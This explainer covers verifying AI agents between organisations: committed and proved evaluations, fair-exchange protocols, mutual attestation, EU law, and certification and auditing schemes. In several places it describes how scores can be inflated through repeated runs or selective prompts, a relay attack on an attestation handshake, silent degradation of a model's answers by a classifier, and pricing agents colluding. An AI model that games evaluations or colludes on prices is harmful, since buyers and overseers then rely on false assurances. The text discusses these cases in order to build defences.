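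South and colleagues suggest a way to use zero-knowledge proofs with less computation. The company answers at once, keeps the data it would need for a proof, and produces one only if the supplier challenges that answer. Suppose the company secretly used another model for 5% of its answers. If the supplier challenged 60 answers at random, it would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that came from the other model. This works only if the company does not know in advance which answers the supplier will challenge.

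A hash of the weights alone is too narrow for either arrangement, because it does not cover the system prompt or any filter around the model. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research group Forethought, gives an example. According to the published documentation for Anthropic's Claude Fable, a classifier would check for attempts to use the model to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service forbade, and silently degrade the model's answers if it found one. A test of the model without the classifier could not reveal this. The company should therefore commit to the whole configuration before the test. That does not force it to deploy the same configuration, but it gives the supplier a fixed value to check later reports against.

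Repeated attempts can also inflate a score. Suppose an agent passes 70% of questions on average, and each run of a test draws 100 new ones. The best of 20 runs will typically score about 79%, and its proof will still be valid. An early commitment can prevent this if it covers the random seed as well as the configuration and questions. Sable derives the seed from a random number that the client supplies, and its arithmetic is exact, so a repeated run gives the same answers. Song's system does not prevent a provider from trying several of its own random numbers and keeping the result it likes best.

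Even with a fixed seed, the company could try 20 slightly different system prompts and publish only the best score. Commitments do not prevent this, so someone has to count the attempts. In the enclave method, the laboratory can count them because it must supply its encrypted questions for every run. It should record each run in a public log before it sends the questions, so that abandoned attempts remain visible. A zero-knowledge proof requires the company to have the questions, and once it has them, it can try out prompts without anyone knowing.

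The laboratory should also publish a salted hash of its questions and scoring rules before the test. It then cannot drop questions after seeing the results, whether to help or harm the company.

Committing to a test does not make it a good one. South and colleagues write that a proved evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and that a score on a private test means nothing without further information about the test. The questions may have little to do with buying cloud services, or be too easy or too few. In Schnabl and colleagues' toxicity test of 500 prompts, the enclave's model gave toxic answers to 2.4% and the GPU's model to 2.6%, a difference of one answer.

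A supplier can ask for the number of questions, the margin of error and a separate proof of some facts about the questions, such as how many involve payments. It can also ask the laboratory to publish each set of questions once it stops using them. Anyone can then hash the set, compare the hash with the value in the log and judge what the score measured.

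## How do two organisations settle what each must show?

A supplier can ask for test scores, audit approvals and logs, but the company may want proof that the supplier keeps customers' data secure before letting its agent reveal anything about its instructions. The supplier may be just as unwilling to describe its security to a caller it has not checked, and whichever side goes first may get nothing back.

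In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two anonymous parties who want to swap signed identity cards. One party can take the other's card and send back nothing, a weather forecast, or somebody else's genuine card. Checking the signature exposes the forecast, and testing whether the sender holds the matching private key exposes the borrowed card. But by then the honest party has revealed its identity.

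### Releasing evidence in stages

Computer scientists developed automated trust negotiation for this problem around 2000. Each side attaches a condition to each of its credentials, and its software releases a credential only when the other side has met the condition. Suppose the renewal agent wants the supplier's discount prices, which the supplier hides from competitors:

1. The agent asks for the prices and shows a credential that it acts for a registered company. The company shows this credential to anyone.
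2. The supplier shows its security certificate. It releases this only to registered companies, because the certificate lists its data centres.
3. The agent checks the certificate and shows an auditor's approval of its model and instructions. The company releases this approval only to suppliers with a current certificate.
4. The supplier checks the approval, sends the prices and opens its ordering system to the agent.

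Either side can still walk away early. The company could leave after step 2 with the list of data centres, and the supplier could leave after step 3 with the audit approval. Staging limits the loss to the latest item, so each side should start with whatever it minds losing least.

The conditions can also block each other. If the supplier shows its certificate only to approved agents, and the company shows the approval only to certified suppliers, neither can show its credential first. Software can detect this if both sides reveal their conditions, but the conditions may be sensitive too. An agent that says it will show its "approval for handling medical records" only to hospitals reveals to everyone that it handles medical records. The company can avoid this by having all its agents answer questions about medical records the same way, whether or not they have the approval.

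### Why neither side can be sure of a fair exchange

An exchange is fair if neither side can get the other's evidence without giving up its own. In 1980 Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee this by themselves. Pagnia and colleagues summarise the proof, which goes as follows for the company and the supplier:

1. Suppose a fair procedure exists. It consists of messages back and forth, so one particular message from the supplier, say its tenth, gives the company enough to use the supplier's evidence.
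2. The supplier does not trust the company, so it sends that message only if it can already use the company's evidence.
3. Just before the tenth message, the supplier therefore has what it wants and the company does not. If the supplier stops there, the exchange is unfair, which contradicts the assumption.

Cutting the evidence into smaller pieces does not avoid the problem, because one piece is still decisive. Some procedures use randomness to make cheating unlikely to benefit the cheater, but they need many messages and usually assume that both sides have similar computing power. According to *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010), even when messages arrive on time, the parties need a participant they all trust beforehand.

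The proof rules out a guarantee, but many exchanges will still go well. For example, a supplier has a reason not to cheat a yearly customer, because it may lose the next renewal. An unknown agent that will never return doesn't have that incentive.

### A third party that handles only disputes

The simplest remedy is an intermediary that collects both sides' evidence, checks it and passes it on. But this intermediary has to take part in every exchange, and it sees everything. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed a method that needs the third party only when someone cheats or a connection fails. In outline, the company and the supplier could use it like this:

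1. The company encrypts its signed approval so that only the third party can read it. It sends the encrypted copy to the supplier with a proof that the copy contains the promised signature.
2. The supplier checks the proof and sends an encrypted copy of its own certificate, also with a proof.
3. Each side sends the other the readable version.
4. If one version does not arrive, the side that is waiting asks the third party to decrypt the copy it holds. The third party first makes sure that the other side can get its item too.

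Either side can ask the third party to end the exchange if it no longer wants to wait, so neither has to guess how long a slow partner might take. A typical exchange needs a few rounds of messages and a few kilobytes of data. The third party must eventually answer, and it must be honest, because a dishonest one could decrypt the company's approval, give it to the supplier and give the company nothing.

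The method works well for signatures, because software can check them exactly. It can also work for a longer document, such as a system prompt, if an auditor has signed its hash. It cannot settle whether a document is good enough. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of software sold with a promise of "high performance", which is too vague for any program to verify. They also warn against letting each side supply the program that checks the other's item. A dishonest side could supply a program that sends it the item and then reports that the check failed.

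Pagnia and colleagues recommend that if one side's item can be revoked, that side should send it first. The supplier can grant the agent access and have it withdrawn later, but the company cannot make the supplier forget a system prompt, so the supplier should grant access before the company shows the prompt. The third party should control the withdrawal, because otherwise the supplier could read the prompt and then withdraw access.

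### Committing to disclose only if the other side does

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies what agents could achieve if they could read and rely on each other's decision programs. Each side chooses a program that determines what it reveals and does, depending on the other side's program. In the paper's example, a country could avoid a war by proving its army is strong, but the inspectors who confirmed this would also discover the army's weak point, so the country refuses the inspection and the war goes ahead.

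A company can face the same choice in a negotiation. Suppose a supplier spends $4,000 to serve each customer. Three customers in four have no other offer and would pay $10,000. The fourth has a rival offer and would pay at most $7,000. The supplier cannot tell them apart, so it asks $10,000 and makes an average profit of $4,500 per customer. At $7,000, it would make only $3,000 per customer.

The company has a rival offer, so it refuses to pay $10,000. It could prove it has the offer by showing a planning file, but the file also reveals how its agent works. The supplier could use that knowledge in its own product, which would earn the supplier $1,000 and cost the company $2,000.

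| What happens | Supplier's profit | Company's gain compared with the rival offer |
|---|---|---|
| The company shows nothing, and the supplier asks $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The company shows the file, and the supplier charges $7,000 and uses what it learned | $4,000 | −$2,000 |
| The company shows the file to a supplier that has committed to charge $6,000 and not use the rest | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Without commitments, the company doesn't show the file, and both sides miss a deal that would benefit them. With commitments, the company's program can show the file only if the supplier's program commits to charging $6,000 and not using the rest of the file. Otherwise, the program shows nothing and the company takes the rival offer. The supplier earns $2,000 by accepting these terms and nothing by refusing, so it accepts.

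Selective disclosure would solve part of this problem more simply, because the company could prove that it has the rival offer while hiding the rest of the file. But the supplier could then charge $7,000, leaving the company no better off than with the rival. DiGiovanni and Clifton likewise find that partial disclosure is sometimes, but not always, enough for an efficient outcome.

#### The result and its assumptions

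DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an outcome can be stable if it is achievable and gives each side at least what that side could expect if the others tried to punish it. This includes every outcome that cannot be improved for one side without hurting another. In the proof, each side submits a program. If all the programs match the expected set, they disclose their information and act as agreed. If one side submits a different program, the others withhold their information from that side and punish it.

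The result depends on strong assumptions:

- A side can hide its information but cannot fake it.
- Each side's program can respond to the other's, and both sides are bound by what their programs decide.
- Both sides start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of private information is. In the example, both know that one customer in four has a rival offer.
- The programs can use a shared source of random numbers that both sides trust.

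The theorem does not determine which stable outcome the two sides will reach. A price of $4,100 or $6,900 would also leave both better off than no deal, but if each side's program would accept only one price and those prices differed, the deal would fail.

Programs that accept only an exact match are fragile, because two programs with the same intentions but different code would reject each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also let each program simulate the other and cooperate if the other would. This could go on forever, with each program simulating the other's simulation of it. To stop it, a program sometimes discloses or cooperates unconditionally, with a small probability *ε*. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most

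*δ* = *u*[(1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1]

where *u* is the most that any side could earn. If *u* is $6,000 and *ε* is 1%, the limit is about $122.

A small *ε* makes the computation very long. The programs are sure to stop only when two successive levels of simulation both draw the unconditional option. With *ε* at 1%, this takes about 10,100 levels on average, and the number of calls multiplies with each level. At 10%, it takes about 110 levels, but a cheat could gain up to about $1,400. The theorem guarantees that the programs finish eventually, but not that they finish in time for a purchase.

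### What real agents would need

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and ability to commit that their result requires. An agent would first have to prove that the program it shows is the one that controls its decisions. Remote attestation could help if a fixed program in an enclave made the disclosures and enforced the terms. A language model's own promise would not be enough, because its commitments may be encoded in its weights, which a separately trained agent may be unable to read.

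Showing the program could also give away the secret it protects. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different implementations may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the decision rules from the private data, so that an agent can reveal only the rules. They also describe a secure box in which copies of both agents read each other's full code. The copies report only their decisions, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the other side's program has refused to disclose.

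They argue that the box needs no mediator, because the agents make all the decisions. But both sides still have to trust the box to keep secrets and deliver the results, so the impossibility proof still applies. The box replaces a trusted person or firm with trusted hardware or cryptography. It also cannot control what the supplier does with the planning file after the exchange. A promise not to copy the agent needs a contract and a way to detect a breach.

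### Mutual attestation in InterSAGE

Existing proposals for agents have more modest aims. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a procedure in which two agents check each other before they work together. Each has an identity card signed by a global registry, which has checked the developer, a hash of the code, the operator and where the agent is deployed. The card also contains the agent's public key and the most it may ever do. A kernel, which is software that keeps the private key away from the agent, carries out the exchange:

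1. The company's kernel checks both cards with the registry. It then signs a random number, valid for 60 seconds, and sends it to the supplier's kernel.
2. The supplier's kernel checks the signature and returns a signed random number of its own.
3. The kernels work out which actions both cards allow. The supplier can narrow this list further, for example by accepting only agents from certain developers.
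4. Each kernel issues a token for the session, limited to the remaining actions.

The procedure can run in three modes:

- **On one machine:** a single kernel serves both agents and needs no network messages between them.
- **Through a service:** a trusted attestation service passes on the messages, remembers registry results and issues the tokens. Each agent's own kernel keeps its private key.
- **Directly:** each side contacts the registry and checks the other for itself. This needs no intermediary but takes longer.

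Zou and colleagues recommend the direct mode for open dealings between organisations and the service for groups of organisations. They give no measurements and leave benchmarks and detailed proofs to later papers.

In the published steps, each side signs a random number that it chose itself, and the signature covers neither the other side's number nor the intended recipient's name. A dishonest agent could therefore start an exchange with the supplier, take the supplier's signed number and pass it to the company as its own reply. At this stage, the company would believe it had reached the supplier. The "shared secret" would not expose the trick, because it is a hash of numbers and signatures that the dishonest agent has already seen. Each side should sign the other's number along with both names, and should get its secret from an encrypted connection.

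Limiting a session to actions that both cards allow may also be too strict. If the company's agent may place orders but not accept them, and the supplier's agent may accept orders but not place them, no action appears on both cards. The permissions would have to describe the joint task, such as "take part in a storage order".

InterSAGE settles what two agents may do together, but it does not release sensitive evidence in stages. A card shows the code the registry examined when issuing it, which may differ from the code running now. Every mode also depends on an honest registry that both organisations accept.

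### What a framework agreement can settle

Organisations that deal with each other regularly can agree in advance on what each must show. Reid and colleagues recommend such rules for federated governance, where several organisations accept a common framework. The table applies four of their recommendations to the renewal.

| Subject | What the agreement could say |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Authorised" means that the company's server confirmed the spending limit within the past ten minutes |
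| Joint testing | Both sides run their agents together in a test environment before the first live order and after any change of model |
| Incidents | Each side reports a compromised agent within four hours and keeps the related records |
| Disputes | A named person or body decides what the agreed terms meant, and both sides must give it their signed logs |

Software can reject a message that lacks a "deadline", but without a shared vocabulary it cannot tell whether the sender meant the dispatch or arrival date. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents send a structured summary of the terms before they commit, which gives the people responsible a chance to spot any difference between the two summaries.

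Joint testing lets each side learn how the other's agent behaves without seeing its prompt or code. Reid and colleagues recommend that the participants share the results and include tests with a deliberately compromised agent, since an attack may spread between agents that each passed their own tests. If the supplier will not take part, the company can build a stand-in, perhaps from another copy of its own agent, but the results will be only as accurate as its guesses about the supplier's agent. Shared test environments for agents from many organisations are still a research problem.

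Incident reporting helps when one organisation sees only a small part of a failure. A strange order might look like a minor fault to the supplier until the company reports that someone has hijacked its agent. Reid and colleagues also recommend that participants agree on a joint response to data leaks before any occur. The dispute clause prevents a deadlock in which each side insists that its own agent acted correctly.

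An agreement should also limit how much each side shows. An organisation cannot take back data once another has received it, so Reid and colleagues recommend mapping the planned data flows and checking them against each participant's legal duties. They also suggest that agents work with placeholders instead of customers' details, such as dates of birth, so that the agents cannot leak those details. Separate software then fills in only the fields that each recipient may see.

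Reid and colleagues give one example of organisations sharing evidence on such terms. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their detection of fraud by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. Reid and colleagues do not test the rules they recommend, so it is unknown how many disputes or failures these would prevent.

In open environments, nobody can impose such an agreement. Reid and colleagues advise each organisation to decide for itself which unknown agents it will deal with, for how much money, after which checks, and when it will withdraw. The supplier might sell a $20 trial to any agent but demand audit approval for a yearly contract. Organisations can also voluntarily share incident reports and follow common standards. Even willing organisations may find this difficult if their agents come from vendors with incompatible identity systems.

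### Legal duties to share and to keep secret

The EU's AI Act makes some disclosures compulsory, mainly between companies that build an AI system together. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits in enough detail for those companies to meet their own obligations. The duty took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Many open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

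Article 25 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider of such a system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. A company that turns somebody else's agent into a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out such a use. These duties are part of the high-risk rules, many of which will apply only from December 2027.

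Both articles protect trade secrets, and neither gives the cloud supplier a right to inspect the renewal agent. The supplier receives an order from the agent but does not build the agent's model into a product. An agent that renews storage is also unlikely to count as high-risk. The company may receive documentation from its model's developer under Article 53, but its contract with the developer determines whether it can pass that on.

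Article 78 requires regulators and others involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain, including source code and trade secrets, confidential. Authorities may request only what they strictly need. The article does not cover a system prompt that the company shows the supplier during a sale, so the company needs a confidentiality clause that states who may read the prompt, for what purpose, and when the supplier must delete it.

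### What rivals may not tell each other

Competition law restricts what information companies that sell similar products can exchange. In the EU, competitors can break the law by sharing their planned prices even if they never agree on what to charge. One company's disclosure can be enough if its rival accepts the information. Sending the information through a shared supplier or platform does not make the exchange lawful. US law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and courts can treat an exchange of prices as evidence of such an agreement.

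A shared log can accidentally reveal commercial information to competitors. Suppose three cloud suppliers join one framework and record their quotes in a log that all of them can read. The log would help a customer settle a dispute, but it would also show each supplier what its rivals charge. The framework could restrict each quote to the supplier and customer concerned, and publish only a cryptographic commitment to it. Incident reports could describe how an attack worked and leave out prices and customers' names. Old or combined figures are usually safer to share than current, individual ones, as long as nobody can work out which company they came from.

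Conditional commitments carry a similar danger. If two suppliers' pricing programs could read each other, each could commit to keep its price high as long as the other did. This is the kind of cooperation that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, but customers would pay higher prices because of it. Reid and colleagues warn that pricing agents may reach the same result without exchanging messages, by learning that rivals match every price cut. They suggest that a marketplace monitor prices across all sellers and suspend agents that appear to collude. Such a marketplace could also let sellers' agents prove facts to customers and to its monitors while preventing rival pricing programs from reading one another.

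## Who can vouch for an agent, and what keeps them honest?

A company with forty suppliers might have to agree on disclosure terms forty times, and forty organisations would then hold parts of its system prompt and logs. It can instead show the evidence to one assessor and let the suppliers rely on the assessor's finding. For the renewal agent, this could work as follows:

1. The company and the assessor sign a contract that lists what the assessor may see, how long it may keep the material and what it may publish.
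2. The assessor reads the system prompt, the tool list and a sample of the logs, then tests the agent.
3. It signs a short finding with a salted hash of the configuration, the tests it ran, the result and an expiry date.
4. Each supplier checks the signature and decides whether the finding covers its order.

A finding can be specific without revealing the evidence behind it. In Mittal's sketch of such a finding, an agent that summarises contract clauses is right about 91% of the time on a named benchmark, and its accuracy falls on texts longer than roughly 8,000 tokens. The finding applies to one version of the model and expires after thirty days.

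Many suppliers can then rely on a single examination, but if it is careless, it misleads all of them. The company being assessed also usually pays the assessor.

### Federations, auditors, registries and insurers

The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts can change any of them.

| Body | Who pays | Who sees what | Who bears the loss if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry federation | Members, through fees | Staff see what the rules require, and other members may see incident reports | The member that relied on the finding, unless the rules say otherwise |
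| Accredited auditor | The company it audits | The auditor sees prompts, code and logs, and suppliers see the finding | Mostly the supplier, though the auditor risks its accreditation and perhaps a negligence claim |
| Public registry with reputation scores | The operator, or agents' owners through listing fees | Everyone sees the scores, and nobody needs to see the configuration | The supplier |
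| Insurer | The company, through its premium | The insurer sees the application, test results and past claims | The insurer, for covered losses up to the policy limit |

A federation can expel members that break its rules, but its members may be rivals, so it needs independent staff to read the evidence. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking federations through a public index called NANDA. For each agent, the index holds a record of at most 120 bytes that points to a longer signed description. Companies, consortiums or certification authorities sign the claims in that description, and authorities in different sectors can vouch for one another. This mutual vouching makes each certificate more widely useful, but a supplier that accepts one authority may then rely on another it has never examined.

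Raskar and colleagues aim to revoke credentials in under a second, using credentials that last less than five minutes. Expiry alone is too slow for this, so a supplier would also have to check each credential's current status.

Reputation scores need no access to secrets. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, defines public registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and the results of independent checks. But if accounts are easy to open, an operator can open a hundred and praise its own agent from each. Mittal notes that defences against fake identities and mutual praise are only partial. The number of agents in a registry is therefore poor evidence that their scores are reliable.

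An insurer has a reason to vet an agent closely because it must pay for harm the agent causes, but only up to the policy's limit. Suppose it charges $50,000 a year for cover that pays at most $1 million. Ignoring other costs, insuring a doubtful agent is profitable on average as long as the yearly chance of a full claim is below 5%, even if the agent could cause $20 million of damage. A liability policy also pays only when the company using the agent is legally responsible, so a supplier harmed by the agent may have to win a dispute first.

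Insurers also depend on failures being spread out. Mittal points out that agents with the same training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. A single flaw in a popular model could therefore produce claims from many policyholders at once.

### Websites that bought a seal of trust

In the 2000s, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold seals that websites could display on their sign-up and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without these seals among about half a million popular websites. The data on site behaviour came from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. Its software gave each site's forms a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a test machine and scanned for spyware.

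Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if good sites are more likely to hold it than bad ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy sites. Edelman still found that sites with the seal did worse after controlling for traffic and type of site, and when comparing only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

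TRUSTe certified websites based largely on what applicants told it about themselves, and charged them up to $7,999 a year. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and did not require any site to change its practices in response. It also told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certifications.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims could be true and the seal could still attract worse sites than average, because neither shows which sites applied. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, while the TRUSTe seal covered privacy policies. Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever its rules covered.

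BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and only three of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy. That number is too small to show that its seal worked. Among sites with downloads or forms, the estimate suggested that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than those without it, but neither this result nor the overall one was statistically significant. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new ones.

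The study does not show that a seal made any site worse, and business buyers are better able than shoppers to read what a certificate covers. But procurement software that accepts any valid certificate would repeat the shoppers' mistake, especially if the certificate is based on the applicant's own statements.

### A trial that changed how auditors were paid

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that could cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors skipped the measurements.

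Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
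- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the pollution limit in 29% of cases. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms working under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using better firms. Plants in the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

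Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot separate their effects. They think the changes support one another. For example, without repeat visits, an auditor could take the higher pay and still write a false report.

The 80% figure should not be applied to agents, but the design is worth copying. A marketplace could collect the fees, assign assessors at random and pay a second laboratory to repeat a fifth of the tests. If an assessor falsified ten reports, there would be about an 89% chance that the second laboratory would repeat at least one of those tests (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Gujarat's earlier rules show that accreditation and rotation can fail if the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor.

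Two conditions in Gujarat are harder to reproduce for agents. The regulator could force plants to take part and close or fine them, whereas a company that dislikes a voluntary scheme for agents can move to a more lenient one. The engineers could also measure the same pollutants at the same outlet a few days later. An agent may have a new model by then, so the company would have to keep the tested configuration available for retesting.

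### The certifier that lost control of its keys

An honest assessor can still fail if someone steals its signing power. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, vouched for websites and government services. An independent auditor checked it every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. DigiNotar still had weak administrator passwords and no antivirus protection.

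Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the report of the firm that investigated the breach, gives this timeline for 2011:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder breaks into DigiNotar's web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar detects the breach and begins revoking the false certificates it knows about |
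| 28 August | Someone publishes a false certificate for Google's sites that DigiNotar had not revoked |
| 30 August | DigiNotar asks Fox-IT to investigate |

Attackers had used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure it had found them all. DigiNotar kept most of its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. Browser makers therefore had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also disrupted legitimate Dutch websites. DigiNotar went bankrupt, but much of the harm fell on the users whose messages the attackers may have read.

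The damage spread so far because browsers trusted about 600 certificate authorities, and any one of them could vouch for any website. A supplier that accepts findings from many assessors faces a similar risk, which it can reduce by limiting each assessor to particular companies or kinds of claim.

#### Making false certificates visible

The breach prompted the development of Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public transparency logs run by several independent organisations. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* states that the logs let the people affected detect wrongly issued certificates but do not prevent them from being issued.

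Public logs still expose a wrongly issued certificate only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the certificates were in public logs, but the company's monitoring did not send alerts for numerical addresses. Cloudflare then mishandled two private reports before responding to a report on a public mailing list. In *Incident Report*, posted to that list, Zhang (2025) warned that three of the certificates were still valid.

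Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but called the detection lucky, because most software that uses this kind of service does not require certificates to be in a log.

A similar log of agent credentials would help a company notice a credential forged in its name. It would work less well against an inflated test score, because a company whose agent receives an undeserved 95% benefits from staying quiet, whereas Cloudflare had a reason to object to a false certificate for its own address. Someone else must repeat the test or compare the score with how the agent performs.

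### Three safeguards against a dishonest assessor

Mittal proposes three safeguards. The first is a repeatable transcript. The assessor names the public benchmark and the random seed it used, and signs a full record of the run. Anyone can then repeat some or all of the test and expose a made-up result. The signed results go into a public append-only log, as website certificates do.

The second safeguard is to make sure callers can manage without the assessor. Before trusting an agent with real work, a caller can test it on a task whose answer the caller already knows. This takes more time and money, but callers can still check agents if the assessor is corrupt.

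The third is a penalty. The assessor deposits a bond, which goes to a harmed caller if a repeated test shows that the assessor inflated the score. To deter cheating, the bond times the chance of being caught must exceed what the assessor gains. If a company would pay $5,000 for a better score and a second laboratory repeats one test in five, the bond must be more than $25,000, which still might not cover the caller's loss.

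Callers can also compare an assessor's scores with their own results. If an agent is right 91% of the time, a caller that gives it 50 tasks should see about 45 or 46 correct answers. If the true rate is 80%, the caller should see about 40, which would rarely happen by chance if the assessor's 91% score were accurate. This check works for a law firm that sends out contracts every day, but a supplier that receives one renewal order a year would need decades to gather enough evidence.

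Mittal built a small simulation in which agents were right either 55% or 92% of the time. Without safeguards, operators soon stopped paying for reliability, and nearly all agents ended up at 55%. When false claims cost more than they earned, the reliability callers got stayed near 92%. The simulation used no language model, and Mittal chose the success rates, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

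Mittal acknowledges that the safeguards have limits. An assessor and a company that collude can profit until callers have seen enough results to notice. Repeating tests costs money. A transcript can expose invented answers, but it cannot show that the assessor chose questions the agent was good at. If outsiders cannot repeat a test, because the questions are private or the agent's answers vary, they have to take the assessor's word.

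#### Can anyone repeat a secret test?

The last of these limits affects many of the tests that matter for agents. A public transcript reveals questions and answers that the laboratory and the company have reasons to keep secret. Anyone repeating the run exactly would also need the model, the system prompt and the tools.

Outsiders could send their own questions to the live agent instead, but they would get only a statistical comparison. If the assessor reports 91 correct answers out of 100 and an outsider finds 86 on 100 new questions of the same kind, chance could easily explain the difference. With 1,000 questions on each side, the same five-point gap would be strong evidence that something was wrong.

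A test can be repeatable and still stay secret if fewer people repeat it. A second laboratory could rerun it under the same confidentiality terms, as the engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. An enclave could also rerun it for a new checker without showing the checker the model or the questions. The supplier would still rely on a small group of checkers or on a chip maker, so the result is weaker than Mittal's ideal of a test that anyone can repeat, but better than a single assessor's word.

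### Certificates and insurance for agents in 2026

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents that a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and data privacy. An auditor examines each certified company once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

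An outside auditor collects the evidence, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. The audit firm Sensiba says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, certification typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first look for gaps and then help the company close them. This may improve the agent, but AIUC is then testing an agent after advising on how to fix it.

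Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that certified companies receive a badge and a full audit report. The report is more useful to a supplier than the badge, because the company decides which agent to certify and AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The cloud supplier would learn little about a company's renewal agent from a certificate for its customer service agent. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

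The main criticism is that AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The company seeking a certificate also chooses its auditor. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them.

AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. In Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist argued that insurance and standards go together. The prospect of insurance losses is a real incentive, but its strength depends on how much of the risk AIUC carries itself. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice AI company ElevenLabs says the certificate enabled "leading insurers" to cover its agents. If other insurers pay the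 claims, AIUC risks mainly its reputation and future business.

The standards body BSI now also offers the audit of operational controls, and the Cloud Security Alliance marks certified companies in its public STAR registry. The listing adds little independent evidence because the alliance, according to the auditor Schellman, also helped develop AIUC-1.

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA, the US accountants' body, partnered with AIUC in October. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how service companies protect data. Its involvement could subject the auditors to outside rules, but companies would still have financial influence over their auditors if they continued to choose and pay them.

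A thorough certification process or a well-known partner does not show that certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones. Edelman could compare certified and uncertified websites because somebody had measured how both behaved. A similar comparison for agents would need incident records for both groups, and insurers may be the first to have enough of them.

### The objection that certification favours large firms

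Mittal warns that certification may concentrate power in a few assessors and that reputation systems may entrench the companies that arrive first. Cost is one reason. A certificate that costs $20,000 in fees and staff time would take 20% of the revenue of a firm that earns $100,000 a year from its agent, but only 0.2% for a firm that earns $10 million. A new firm also has no track record, however good its agent is.

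Small firms may be worse off without certification. Buyers who cannot check quality tend to stay with well-known names, so a trusted certificate could help a small firm compete. One audit may also cost the firm less than answering forty suppliers' questionnaires. Suppliers can help by not requiring a certificate for small orders, and a scheme could set its fees by revenue.

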